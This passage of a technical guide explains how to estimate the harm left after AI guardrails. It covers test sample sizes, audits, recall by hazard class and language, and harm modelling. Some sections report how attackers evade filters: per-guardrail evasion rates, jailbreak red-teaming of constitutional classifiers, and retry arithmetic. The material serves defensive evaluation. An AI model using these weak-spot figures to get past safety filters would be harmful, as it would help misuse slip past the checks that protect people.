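(1 − m)^60 = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The clean result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. A guardrail with a miss rate above 4.9% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through this test without a miss. This doesn't mean that the miss rate is 5%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower.

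A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which gives 3/60, or 5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact formula gives the number of cases needed for tighter bounds:

| Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the guardrail misses one case, the company needs 473 test cases instead of 299 to show a miss rate below 1%. It can't fix the guardrail to catch the missed case and then claim zero misses on the same test, because the guardrail has been adjusted using that test.

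Independence between cases matters a great deal in small tests. Suppose the 60 cases are six scenarios with ten rewordings each, and the guardrail gives the same verdict on every rewording of a scenario. The company has only six independent results, and the upper bound rises from 5% to 39%. A statement that reports "no miss found in 60 cases" should also give the number of distinct scenarios.

Real traffic contains only about two biological-weapons messages a month, so the company would need more than twelve years to collect 299. Experts have to write the missing cases instead, and the company has to store them securely because a realistic set could itself be dangerous.

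### Auditing messages that passed

After release, the company wants to know how many harmful messages the guardrail lets through. Its figure of 1,450 missed fraud messages a month depends on its test and its estimate of fraud traffic. The company can check more directly with an audit, in which people read a sample of the messages that passed and count the misses.

A random sample is the simplest kind, but it finds few misses. If auditors checked 20,000 random messages from the roughly 10 million that passed, they would find about 3 fraudulent ones. Finding 3 is consistent with anything from about 300 to 4,400 misses in the month. Even if the company knew that the guardrail had caught exactly 3,550 fraudulent messages, the guardrail's recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

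Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many labels random audits need. If 0.1% of passed content is harmful, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labels. In the invented deployment, fraud makes up only 0.0145% of passed messages, so the same formula gives about 660,000 labels. To measure recall, auditors also have to label a sample of blocked messages, because some are false positives.

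Auditors can find far more misses by reading the messages that the guardrail nearly blocked. Suppose the 100,000 passed messages with scores closest to the threshold contain 80% of the missed fraud, or 1,160 messages. If auditors read 20,000 of the 100,000 at random, they would find about 232 fraudulent messages, enough to show developers which common scams the guardrail misses.

The other 290 misses are spread among 9.9 million lower-scoring messages, and this audit can't find any of them. They include the unusual scams that the guardrail doesn't recognise. In practice the company wouldn't know the 80% figure. If it scaled up the 232 finds, it would estimate 1,160 misses and have no sign that the real number was higher.

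A better audit samples heavily near the threshold but still takes some messages from the rest of the score range. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which auditors group content by classifier score, label a random sample from each group and weight each result by the group's size. A poor classifier reduces the labeling saved but doesn't bias the estimate. In simulations, this method needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did, and on six Reddit communities it needed 15% to 42% fewer.

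Pinterest uses a related method every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company samples posts more often if they have many views or a high risk score. Every post keeps some chance of selection, and the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Compared with sampling by views alone, using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, however, relying most heavily on the scores made the confidence interval nearly three times wider than relying on them moderately, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights in the estimate.

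Neither method makes the low-scoring misses easy to find. If the invented company labels 5,000 of its 9.9 million lower-scoring messages and finds no fraud, the zero-miss formula still gives an upper bound of about 5,900 misses in the 9.9 million. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, shows how quickly the review workload grows. Moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of posts would find 60% of the hate speech, but they would have to review 10% to find 76%.

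One remedy is to choose the audit sample with a second classifier that was trained differently. A scam that the guardrail scores at 0.02 might score 0.6 on the second classifier. A second classifier is also necessary when the guardrail's software returns no score, as with Llama Guard in Mozilla.ai's library.

### Mistakes by the auditors

When misses are rare, even a very accurate labeller can produce more false finds than real ones. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the apparent violations are false. With the same labeller, the invented company would get about 20 false finds and 3 real ones in its random audit, compared with about 20 false finds and 232 real ones near the threshold.

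If the company knows how often its labeller is wrong, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the labeller's false-positive rate and r is its recall. When a hazard is rare, a small error in f can badly distort the corrected estimate. If the company believes f is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, its estimate for a month with 10 million messages will include about 1,000 misses that didn't happen. Having a second person check every apparent miss is usually safer.

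Wei and colleagues argue that people must supply the labels, because a classifier's errors would carry over into the estimate. Dobi and colleagues label with a language model instead, which cuts labelling costs by more than 90%, and regularly compare its labels with human judgments. But if the labelling model and the guardrail being audited have similar training, they may miss the same messages, and the audit will overestimate recall. Checking only the messages the labelling model flagged won't reveal this, so people also need to read some of the messages that both models labelled safe.

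All of these audits require the company to keep and read private conversations, including some about self-harm. Its privacy rules may limit the sample size before its budget does.

### User reports, bug bounties and capture-recapture

User reports cost less and can reveal kinds of misses that no classifier picks out, but they are a poor basis for counting misses. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms, and that some users don't report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. A private chat assistant will probably get even fewer reports of fraud, because the fraudster is usually the only person who sees the conversation. A victim who receives the letter may not know that an AI system wrote it.

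Bug bounties pay outsiders to find inputs that get past the guardrail. A successful submission proves that a particular weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often real users exploit it. The number of submissions depends partly on the reward and on how many skilled people take part, so a month without submissions could mean that the guardrail improved or that participants lost interest.

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete searches to estimate how much both of them missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many in a second catch have marks. If the first search finds A misses, the second finds B and both find the same C, the estimated total is:

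total misses = A × B / C

Suppose the audit near the threshold finds 232 missed fraud messages, the company finds 50 through reports from banks and victims, and 8 are on both lists. The audit found 8 of the 50 reported messages, or 16%, so its 232 messages are probably about 16% of all missed fraud messages. The estimated total is therefore 232 × 50 / 8, or 1,450.

This works only under demanding assumptions. Both searches must cover the same period and the same set of misses, every entry must be a real miss, and the company must be able to tell when two records refer to the same message. Appearing on one list must also not change a message's chance of appearing on the other.

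The last assumption is likely to fail for guardrails. If all 50 reported messages are conventional scams with scores near the threshold, the audit will find about 10 of them, because auditors read a fifth of that group. The estimate then falls to 1,160, which omits the 290 unusual misses. If the reports mostly concern unusual scams, the overlap might be only 4, and the estimate would double to 2,900. Chance can have a similar effect when the overlap is this small. With 5 shared messages instead of 8, the estimate would be 2,320.

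Obvious scams are probably easier both for auditors to find and for victims to report, so the calculated total is more likely to be too low than too high. The company can still use it to check its other figures. If the company includes the total in its statement, it should name the two searches, give the size of their overlap and describe the total as a probable minimum.

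## How much does recall vary between hazard classes, languages and attackers?

The invented company's 71% recall on fraud was measured on single English messages whose writers weren't trying to evade the filter. Published tests suggest that a guardrail's recall can differ by tens of percentage points between hazard classes, languages or attackers, sometimes falling from most cases to almost none.

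### Hazard classes

Harsh and colleagues presented the broadest recent comparison of open guardrails at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They ran 14 guardrails on 79,331 English samples from four datasets and sorted the unsafe samples into eight hazard classes. Qwen Guard had the highest overall recall, 83.97%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 25% of the unsafe samples, and MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier, caught 16%.

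| Hazard class | Average of 14 guardrails | Qwen Guard | Nemotron Safety | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 98% | 93% | 82% | 42% |
| Violence | 71% | 98% | 96% | 81% | 19% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89% | 71% | 33% | 48% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89% | 83% | 30% | 78% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82% | 74% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 54% | 78% | 76% | 19% | 90% |
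| Profanity | 51% | 76% | 85% | 12% | 92% |
| Threats | 43% | 73% | 61% | 21% | 44% |

The hazards that are hardest to catch differ between guardrails. EthicalEye, a small classifier with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, does best on profanity and harassment and catches only 19% of violent content, which is almost the reverse of Llama Guard 4's pattern. A deployer therefore can't assume that its own guardrail is weakest on threats just because the average guardrail is.

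Qwen Guard had high recall, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 46% of the safe samples. Some of these probably had toxicity scores just under the cut-off for "unsafe". Even so, a chat assistant that blocked close to that share of harmless messages would be impractical.

### Do the labels match what each guardrail was built to catch?

Some of the low recall figures come from a mismatch between the test and the guardrail. Intel's PoliteGuard rates politeness, but Harsh and colleagues counted its "impolite" verdict as "unsafe". It flagged 59% of the unsafe samples and about 54% of the safe ones, which is close to flagging at random.

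Llama Guard 4 is a less clear case because its policy may explain only some of its misses. It has no profanity class and covers harassment and threats only as part of non-violent crimes, according to *CircleGuardBench*, a guardrail benchmark from the vendor White Circle. Letting an insult through may therefore be correct under Meta's policy. But Llama Guard 4 also missed 67% of hate content and 70% of sexual content, even though each has its own class.

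Two other guardrails also missed many of the hazards they were meant to catch. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety has a category for threats but missed 39% of them. MetaHateBERT caught only 20% of the hate speech, although Harsh and colleagues attribute its poor overall result to a failure to generalise beyond hate speech.

The labels may account for many of these misses. Most threats and profanity came from RealToxicityPrompts, which scores each sample by averaging the toxicity of a prompt and the text that followed it. Harsh and colleagues state that they evaluated only prompts. If the guardrails weren't given the text that followed, some of the "unsafe" samples contained nothing for them to detect.

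All of the self-harm samples, by contrast, came from BeaverTails, which people labelled by hand. The gap between self-harm and threats could therefore partly reflect differences between the datasets. Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of the unsafe samples in BeaverTails and 22% in RealToxicityPrompts. Qwen Guard, which ranked first overall, caught only 55% of the 154 samples from a third dataset, StrongREJECT, while each of the next four guardrails caught all of them.

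The class sizes are also unclear. They add up to 78,380, but only 43,393 samples were unsafe, so either many samples belong to several classes or the counts include safe samples. The self-harm class is too small to tell the best guardrails apart.

The comparison is good evidence that recall differs widely between classes, but weak evidence for any guardrail's exact recall on a given class. A deployer could use it to decide which classes to test first.

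A second comparison from 2026 has a different gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which made several of the guardrails tested. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the analysis as independent. All the guardrails ran on one shared set of 7,232 prompts. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 of them, WildGuardTest 1,699 and XSTest only 450.

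The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. Artificial Analysis also reports average recall and recall for each dataset, but not recall by hazard class. It advises operators of high-stakes products to treat recall on the harms in their domain as more important than overall F1, but they would have to measure that recall themselves.

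Artificial Analysis's notes on method show that a single score depends on many choices. Artificial Analysis wrote the policy for guardrails that accept a written one. Google advertises four categories for ShieldGemma, but the model had to apply a much broader guideline. The Allen Institute created both the WildGuard model and the WildGuardTest dataset, so the dataset could favour the model.

According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, from Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. Under this rule, a deployer can compare guardrails within each of these studies but not between them.

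### Domains and guardrail versions

A filter may handle fraud against a bank's customers quite differently from fraud in a court filing. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains. It appears to use the same policy-based benchmark as POLY-GUARD. The table gives recall for four of the 19.

| Domain | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Azure Content Safety |
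|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 36% | 55% | 85% | 13% |
| Data protection (GDPR) | 60% | 3% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Finance | 83% | 61% | 77% | 0% |
| Law | 87% | 66% | 64% | 0.3% |
| Education | 31% | 23% | 65% | 2% |
| Code generation | 36% | 29% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 86% | 76% | 86% | 2% |

Llama Guard 4 had higher recall than Llama Guard 2 on social media and lower recall in every other domain. A deployer that upgraded but kept the old figures in its residual-risk statement would greatly overstate recall on data protection.

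Recall alone can also make the older version, Llama Guard 2, look better than it was. Each unsafe case has a harmless counterpart, so about half of the cases should be harmless. If so, Llama Guard 2's F1 and recall in law imply that it flagged about 92% of the harmless cases there. WildGuard's recall in law was 64%, but it flagged only about 3% of the harmless cases, which makes it far more useful.

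Steady recall isn't necessarily good either. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model caught between 44% and 53% of unsafe cases in every domain, with precision of about 50%. Random guessing would do as well on a test where half the cases are harmless, with an F1 of about 0.5. The model's average F1 was 0.485 and the larger version's was 0.423, both below that baseline, though Kang and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that small guardrails can beat bigger ones.

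Recall can vary just as much within one domain. On cases based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 across guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, a category close to fraud. Across successive Llama Guard versions, F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, while F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4.

In the code and cybersecurity domains, most guardrails scored higher on conversations than on single statements or requests, by more than 5% on average. The invented company's recall could therefore differ on longer conversations.

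### Risks that no single message reveals

A harmful step by an agent can look exactly like a harmless one. For example, publishing a promotional product update is routine if a manager has approved it but a violation if nobody has, and a filter that checks only the publish command can't distinguish the two cases.

*LatentRiskBench* (October 2026) tests how much the detection of violations depends on seeing earlier steps, using 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but the earlier steps make it a violation in one and acceptable in the other. A language model that saw only the final action detected 9% of the violations. It detected 96% when it received the earlier steps and had to work out the relevant facts, such as who had approved what and where the data was going.

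The benchmark's residual-risk measure, the share of risky cases that still end in a violation, is broken down by where the evidence of risk appears:

| Guardrail | Evidence visible locally (30 cases) | Evidence in the action itself (24 cases) | Evidence only in the workflow's state (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword filter | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67% | 92% | 100% |
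| Language model as judge | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| GuardAgent | 8% | 17% | 39% |

Access to more history did not solve the problem by itself. One rule-based guardrail had access to all the earlier steps but made no inferences from them, and it left 92% of the state-dependent violations in place.

These percentages partly reflect the benchmark's design, because the 100 cases were written to make the final action look innocent. The overall scores also need care. *LatentRiskBench* gives the language-model judge an overall residual risk of 32%, which it describes as weighted by the number of cases, but weighting the three groups by their listed sizes gives about 49%.

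In a four-week audit of an online retailer's marketing agent doing real work, only 8% of workflows ended in a visible policy violation. When the auditing model took earlier steps into account, 61% of the cases carried an unresolved policy risk, such as a campaign draft that contained internal pricing and was about to go to an outside platform. The outcome figures looked reassuring because many of these actions hadn't yet done any harm.

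A residual-risk statement should therefore mark state-dependent hazards as "not covered" by a filter that checks single actions, even if the filter has high recall on visible hazards.

### Languages

The differences between languages can be as large as those between hazard classes. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports the recall of an earlier NVIDIA guardrail, Nemotron Safety Guard V2, on harmful prompts from XSafety, a multilingual test set:

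| Language | Recall |
|---|---|
| English | 70% |
| Chinese | 24% |
| French | 20% |
| German | 18% |
| Arabic | 14% |
| Hindi | 13% |
| Japanese | 11% |

French and German are widely spoken, so a deployer can't assume that a guardrail works in a language just because many people speak it. The gap between languages also depends on the test. On another dataset, the same guardrail's F1 was 91% in English and 47% in Japanese when it classified prompts, but 96% and 79% when it classified responses. On a third dataset, Llama Guard 4 had a higher F1 in Hindi (75%) than in English (63%).

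NVIDIA trained its next version on data made with the *CultureGuard* method and lists nine supported languages. A residual-risk statement about that newer model shouldn't use the V2 figures. It also shouldn't give the list of languages on its own, because a supported language without a recall figure is untested.

Raising recall in a new language can also make a classifier flag harmless text. In early evaluation, *HaloGuard 1.0* missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. One early design added translations of harmful prompts to the training data, but no translations of harmless ones. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Such a filter would have excellent recall in Chinese, but it would block so many harmless prompts that it would be useless to Chinese speakers.

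One way around this is to measure whether a filter can tell harmful messages from harmless ones that resemble them, regardless of its threshold. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, did this for five open filters in eleven languages, using hate-speech tests in which the same word might appear in an attack and in a friendly remark. The filters did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of filter and language.

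More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. Changing the threshold doesn't help a filter that is near chance, because any increase in the share of harmful content it catches comes with a roughly equal increase in the share of harmless content it flags.

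Sabadin and colleagues also warn against judging fairness by false positives alone. A filter that flags nothing in Arabic has a false-positive rate of zero in that language, but it gives Arabic speakers no protection. A fairness assessment therefore needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates for each language.

Better training data may not close the gap quickly. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained small guardrails on English and African-language data together, and they still performed better on English. Its tests of main models raise a separate problem, because a garbled reply can look like a refusal. A team that measures safety from the final answer could therefore mistake poor output for good protection in a language that the assistant writes badly.

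The main model's own training may narrow the gap between English and other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested models' built-in safeguards instead of separate filters. It found that these safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that they protected least against jailbreaks.

Sometimes language hardly matters because the guardrail misses most cases of a hazard in every language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 6% of English prompts for misinformation, 4% of French and Arabic ones and none in Igbo. A deployer would learn little from translating the test into more languages before finding a guardrail that covers misinformation.

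Suppose that 1,000 of the invented company's 5,000 fraudulent messages a month are in languages other than English, and that the guardrail's recall on those is 20%. It would miss 1,160 English messages and 800 in other languages, a total of 1,960 rather than the 1,450 in the statement. Overall recall would be 61%, even if the English test was accurate.

### People who try to get past the filter

Recall on ordinary cases is an average over messages that people would send whether or not there was a guardrail. Someone who wants to evade the guardrail keeps changing a message until it passes, so the risk depends on whether they can find a weak spot and how much work that takes. Once they find one, they can use it every time, even if it almost never comes up in ordinary traffic and so has little effect on measured recall.

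Kang and colleagues measured the difference. They took cases that five leading guardrails had all caught, altered them to evade detection and counted how many then passed. The results for finance show how little ordinary recall reveals:

| Guardrail | Recall on ordinary finance cases | Share of caught cases that passed after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 4% |
| LLM Guard | 76% | 33% |
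| Granite Guardian (5B) | 74% | 84% |
| MDJudge 2 | 63% | 59% |
| Aegis Defensive | 61% | 42% |

WildGuard and Granite Guardian differ little in ordinary recall, but when messages were altered, WildGuard still caught 96% of the cases and Granite Guardian caught 16%. Across all eight domains, an average of 20% of altered messages got past WildGuard and 93% got past Granite Guardian. These figures may be optimistic because the test started from cases that were easy enough for all five guardrails to catch.

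Kang and colleagues also found that evasion succeeded less often for more severe risks. In their cases, drawn from the EU AI Act, practices that the law prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, were harder to get past the filters than less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. "Severe" here refers to legal status in a single domain, so this does not imply that requests about biological weapons are also hard to disguise.

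### What repeated attempts do to a miss rate

Even an attacker with no skill can simply try again. Let m be the chance that the guardrail misses any one attempt. It catches one attempt with probability 1 − m. If the attempts are independent, it catches all k of them with probability (1 − m)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − m)^k

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

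| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The invented biological-weapons test had no misses, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 4.9%. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. To reduce that chance to 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.26%, and the company would need roughly 1,170 test cases without a miss to support that claim.

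Real attempts are rarely independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. If the guardrail gives the same verdict to every version of a request, 20 attempts give an attacker little more chance of success than one. In the extreme case, the guardrail always passes the requests of 5% of attackers and always blocks the rest, so the overall chance of success stays at 5% however often they try.

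Attackers who learn from each refusal succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the miss rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts is about 96%. An attacker can also share what worked, so the next person needs only one attempt.

The main model may still refuse requests that the guardrail misses, and the deployer can also limit the number of attempts. If the invented company suspended accounts after five flags, the table's figure for the chance of at least one miss, at a 5% miss rate, would fall from 64% to 23% per account. The reduction would not apply to a person who can open new accounts.

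### Published results for constitutional classifiers

An attacker's success depends on effort, so a robustness test should measure effort too. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on attacker effort, for guardrails it calls constitutional classifiers. It trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version.

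In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested that design again alongside newer ones. They recruited red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and asked them for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most questions in a domain. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, according to an automated grader.

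| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for the 4 that worked on all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the 1 that worked on all eight |
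| Two stages: a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average for all 5 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the newer designs are more robust. The number of vulnerabilities found fell from 13 to 2, but the second system also received a third as many queries. If both systems had the same underlying rate and each discovery were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The longer discovery time supports their conclusion but is based on a single case. The two-stage test also used different questions and rewards, so its row is harder to compare with the others.

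The final system adds a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a strategy that drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The result is "no miss found" by this pool of testers in that time. Testers in the bounty programme had also found no such strategy against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

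The final system was more robust and also flagged less of Anthropic's real traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.38% for the first generation. At these rates, about 5,000 of the invented company's 10 million monthly messages would be flagged, instead of 38,000. Almost all of the 5,000 would still be false alarms, because the invented data includes about two real biological-weapons requests a month, but far fewer customers would notice.

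None of these rates is a miss rate. The two-stage system had one high-risk vulnerability per 114,000 queries, but it would be wrong to record this as "recall above 99.99%", because most of the queries were steps in a search for a vulnerability, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

A residual-risk statement should therefore report resistance to evasion in a separate entry, with the number of queries, the hours spent, the testers' skill and what counted as success. The invented company has none of this information. Its entry for biological weapons should read "no miss found in 60 ordinary cases; resistance to evasion not tested".

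## How do missed cases become an estimate of remaining harm?

The invented company's head of consumer safety accepted the fraud risk on condition that an estimate of losses would follow by 1 December. The company already has a count of missed messages. It now needs to estimate what those messages lead to, and the simplest way is to multiply five factors:

expected harm = traffic × prevalence × miss rate × chance that a miss leads to harm × severity

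For AI risks in general, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) similarly multiplies how often a chain of events starts by how likely it is to run to the end and by how much harm results.

### One factor at a time

The first three factors give the number of misses. For fraud, that is 10,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.29, or 1,450 a month.

| Hazard class (invented data) | Harmful messages a month | Miss rate | Misses a month | Range from test chance alone |
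|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | about 1,000 | 7% | about 70 | about 50 to 100 |
| Fraud | about 5,000 | 29% | about 1,450 | about 1,200 to 1,700 |
| Biological weapons | about 2 | at most 4.9% | at most about 0.1 | 0 to about 0.1 |

The company can count its traffic in server logs and measure the miss rate in labelled tests. Prevalence comes from audits and is much less certain, especially for rare hazards. If an average month brings two biological-weapons requests, a month with none and a month with four would both be normal, so a few months of data are too few to establish the average. The estimate of "at most about 0.1" misses a month therefore holds only if the figure of two is right. A rate of 0.1 a month means one miss every ten months on average, and about a 69% chance of at least one in a year.

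The chance that a miss leads to harm is usually a guess, but it is easier to discuss when the company splits it into steps. Suppose the assistant helps with half of the fraudulent requests that pass the guardrail, fraudsters use one in five of those answers, and 4% of those attempts succeed. Each figure is a share of the cases left from the previous step, so the chance that a miss leads to harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.4%.

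Splitting the chance also shows which parts the company could measure. It can send the 87 fraud cases that its guardrail missed in testing to the assistant and count how many get a useful answer. It can't observe the later steps, so it must ask banks, victims or fraud investigators about them. Murray and colleagues warn against splitting too finely, because experts may imagine a different route to harm at each step, and the combined figure would then not match any coherent scenario. Experts also tend to give too much weight to recent, well-publicised failures, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

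Severity estimates should be based on the cases the guardrail misses, which may differ from the average case. Fake invoices and false bank notices made up 30% of the company's fraud test but 59% of the misses. If these scams cost victims more than others do, the average loss across all fraud will understate the average loss per missed case.

The statement should also specify whether it estimates all the harm connected with missed messages or only the harm the assistant adds, since a fraudster who gets no help may write the letter anyway. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI and then how much AI raises it. This method measures the added harm but requires another set of estimates.

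The number of missed messages can also be a misleading measure of harm. The 1,450 missed messages could come from 1,450 people or from 50 people who sent 29 each, and one good letter can go to thousands of victims. For misuse, Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each actor makes.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single figure for fraud losses would hide how much of it is guesswork. Suppose the company gives each factor a range that it is about 90% sure contains the true value:

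| Factor (invented data) | Range for fraud | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages a month | 2,500 to 10,000 | Audits |
| Miss rate | 24% to 34% | Test |
| Chance that a miss leads to a loss | 0.1% to 2% | Mostly a guess |
| Average loss | $500 to $5,000 | Mostly a guess |

Multiplying all the low ends gives $300 a month, and multiplying all the high ends gives $340,000. Neither is likely, because all four factors would have to be extreme in the same direction.

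Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range. A computer draws a value for each factor, favouring the middle of its range, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times. If the factors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about $1,300 and $76,000. The median is about $10,000, but the mean, which is the "expected harm", is about $21,000 because a few very large results pull it up.

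The miss rate has taken the company the most work, but it contributes less than 1% of the spread on that logarithmic scale, so knowing it exactly would barely change the range. Narrowing the estimated chance of a loss from a twentyfold range to a fourfold one would shrink the result to about $2,200 to $46,000. An afternoon with a bank's fraud team might therefore narrow the range more than another thousand test cases would.

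That conclusion holds only if the true miss rate is within the estimated range, and poor recall in languages other than English could push it above 34%.

The assumption that prevalence and the chance of a loss are independent is also questionable. If scams written with the assistant start to succeed more often, more fraudsters will use it, so both will rise together. High values would then coincide more often than in the simulation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their models, which don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success.

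### Why the smallest count may carry the largest risk

The company misses at most about 0.1 biological-weapons requests a month, fewer than one for every 14,000 missed fraud messages. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion, and one missed request in 100,000 contributes to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.00001 × $10 billion, or $10,000 a month, which is the same order of magnitude as the loss from fraud. It rises to $100,000 a month if the chance is one in 10,000 and falls to $1,000 if the chance is one in a million.

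The biological-weapons class therefore has a larger expected loss than fraud if the chance is above roughly one in 50,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the company can't use this calculation to tell which class is worse, and the low count doesn't show that the biological-weapons class is less harmful.

An average also hides how often harm occurs and whether it can be reversed. Fraud losses occur every month, in amounts a bank can sometimes refund. A biological attack would almost certainly not happen in any given month, but its harm could not be undone. Many people would accept the fraud losses but not the risk of an attack, even if the two averages were equal.

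Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that, for global catastrophes, a precise probability matters less to a decision than the size of the possible harm and a reasoned, non-trivial chance of it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately because their own ranges describe uncertainty about the average and probably understate total risk when rare events are very large. A residual-risk statement should also model extreme outcomes separately and never combine biological weapons and fraud in one total.

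### Why recalls cannot simply be multiplied

The count so far assumes a single guardrail. Suppose the company adds a second filter that also checks every message and can block it. The new filter has 60% recall on all fraud, but its recall on the 1,450 messages that the guardrail misses may differ. If it also caught 60% of those, 580 would remain.

That works only if the two filters fail independently, meaning that a message the guardrail misses is no harder for the new filter than any other. What the company needs is conditional recall, the share of cases missed by one layer of protection that the next layer catches:

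remaining misses = misses of the first layer × (1 − conditional recall of the second)

If conditional recall is 20%, the new filter leaves 1,160 fraudulent messages, twice as many as the company expected. Its recall on all fraud is still 60%:

| Fraudulent messages a month (invented data) | New filter catches | New filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail catches | 2,710 | 840 | 3,550 |
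| Guardrail misses | 290 | 1,160 | 1,450 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The guardrail already blocked most of what the new filter catches. Together they have 77% recall, compared with 71% for the guardrail alone and the 88% they would have if their misses were independent.

The 60% figure alone doesn't determine how many misses will remain, because the 3,000 messages that the new filter catches could include all 1,450 of the guardrail's misses or none of them.

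Two filters can miss the same cases even if they share no code, because some cases are harder to catch than others. The guardrail missed 51 of the 90 fake invoices and bank notices in the company's test and 36 of the other 210 cases. Suppose the new filter catches 30% of the invoices and notices and 73% of the rest, or 60% overall. Even if the two filters fail independently within each group, the new filter catches only about 48% of the guardrail's misses, because most of those misses are invoices and notices.

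The few direct measurements on AI safeguards also show correlated failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven defences against single-message jailbreaks. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs of defences that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both defences fail on exactly the same cases. More attacks got through the whole stack than one would predict by multiplying the defences' individual miss rates.

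The company's table has a correlation of about 0.52. About 910 fraudulent messages would remain at a correlation of 0.30. At 0.75, about 1,410 would remain, and the second filter would be nearly useless. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the study tested one attacker against one model and didn't cover fraud. Most of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, but they concluded that they couldn't identify the cause from their data.

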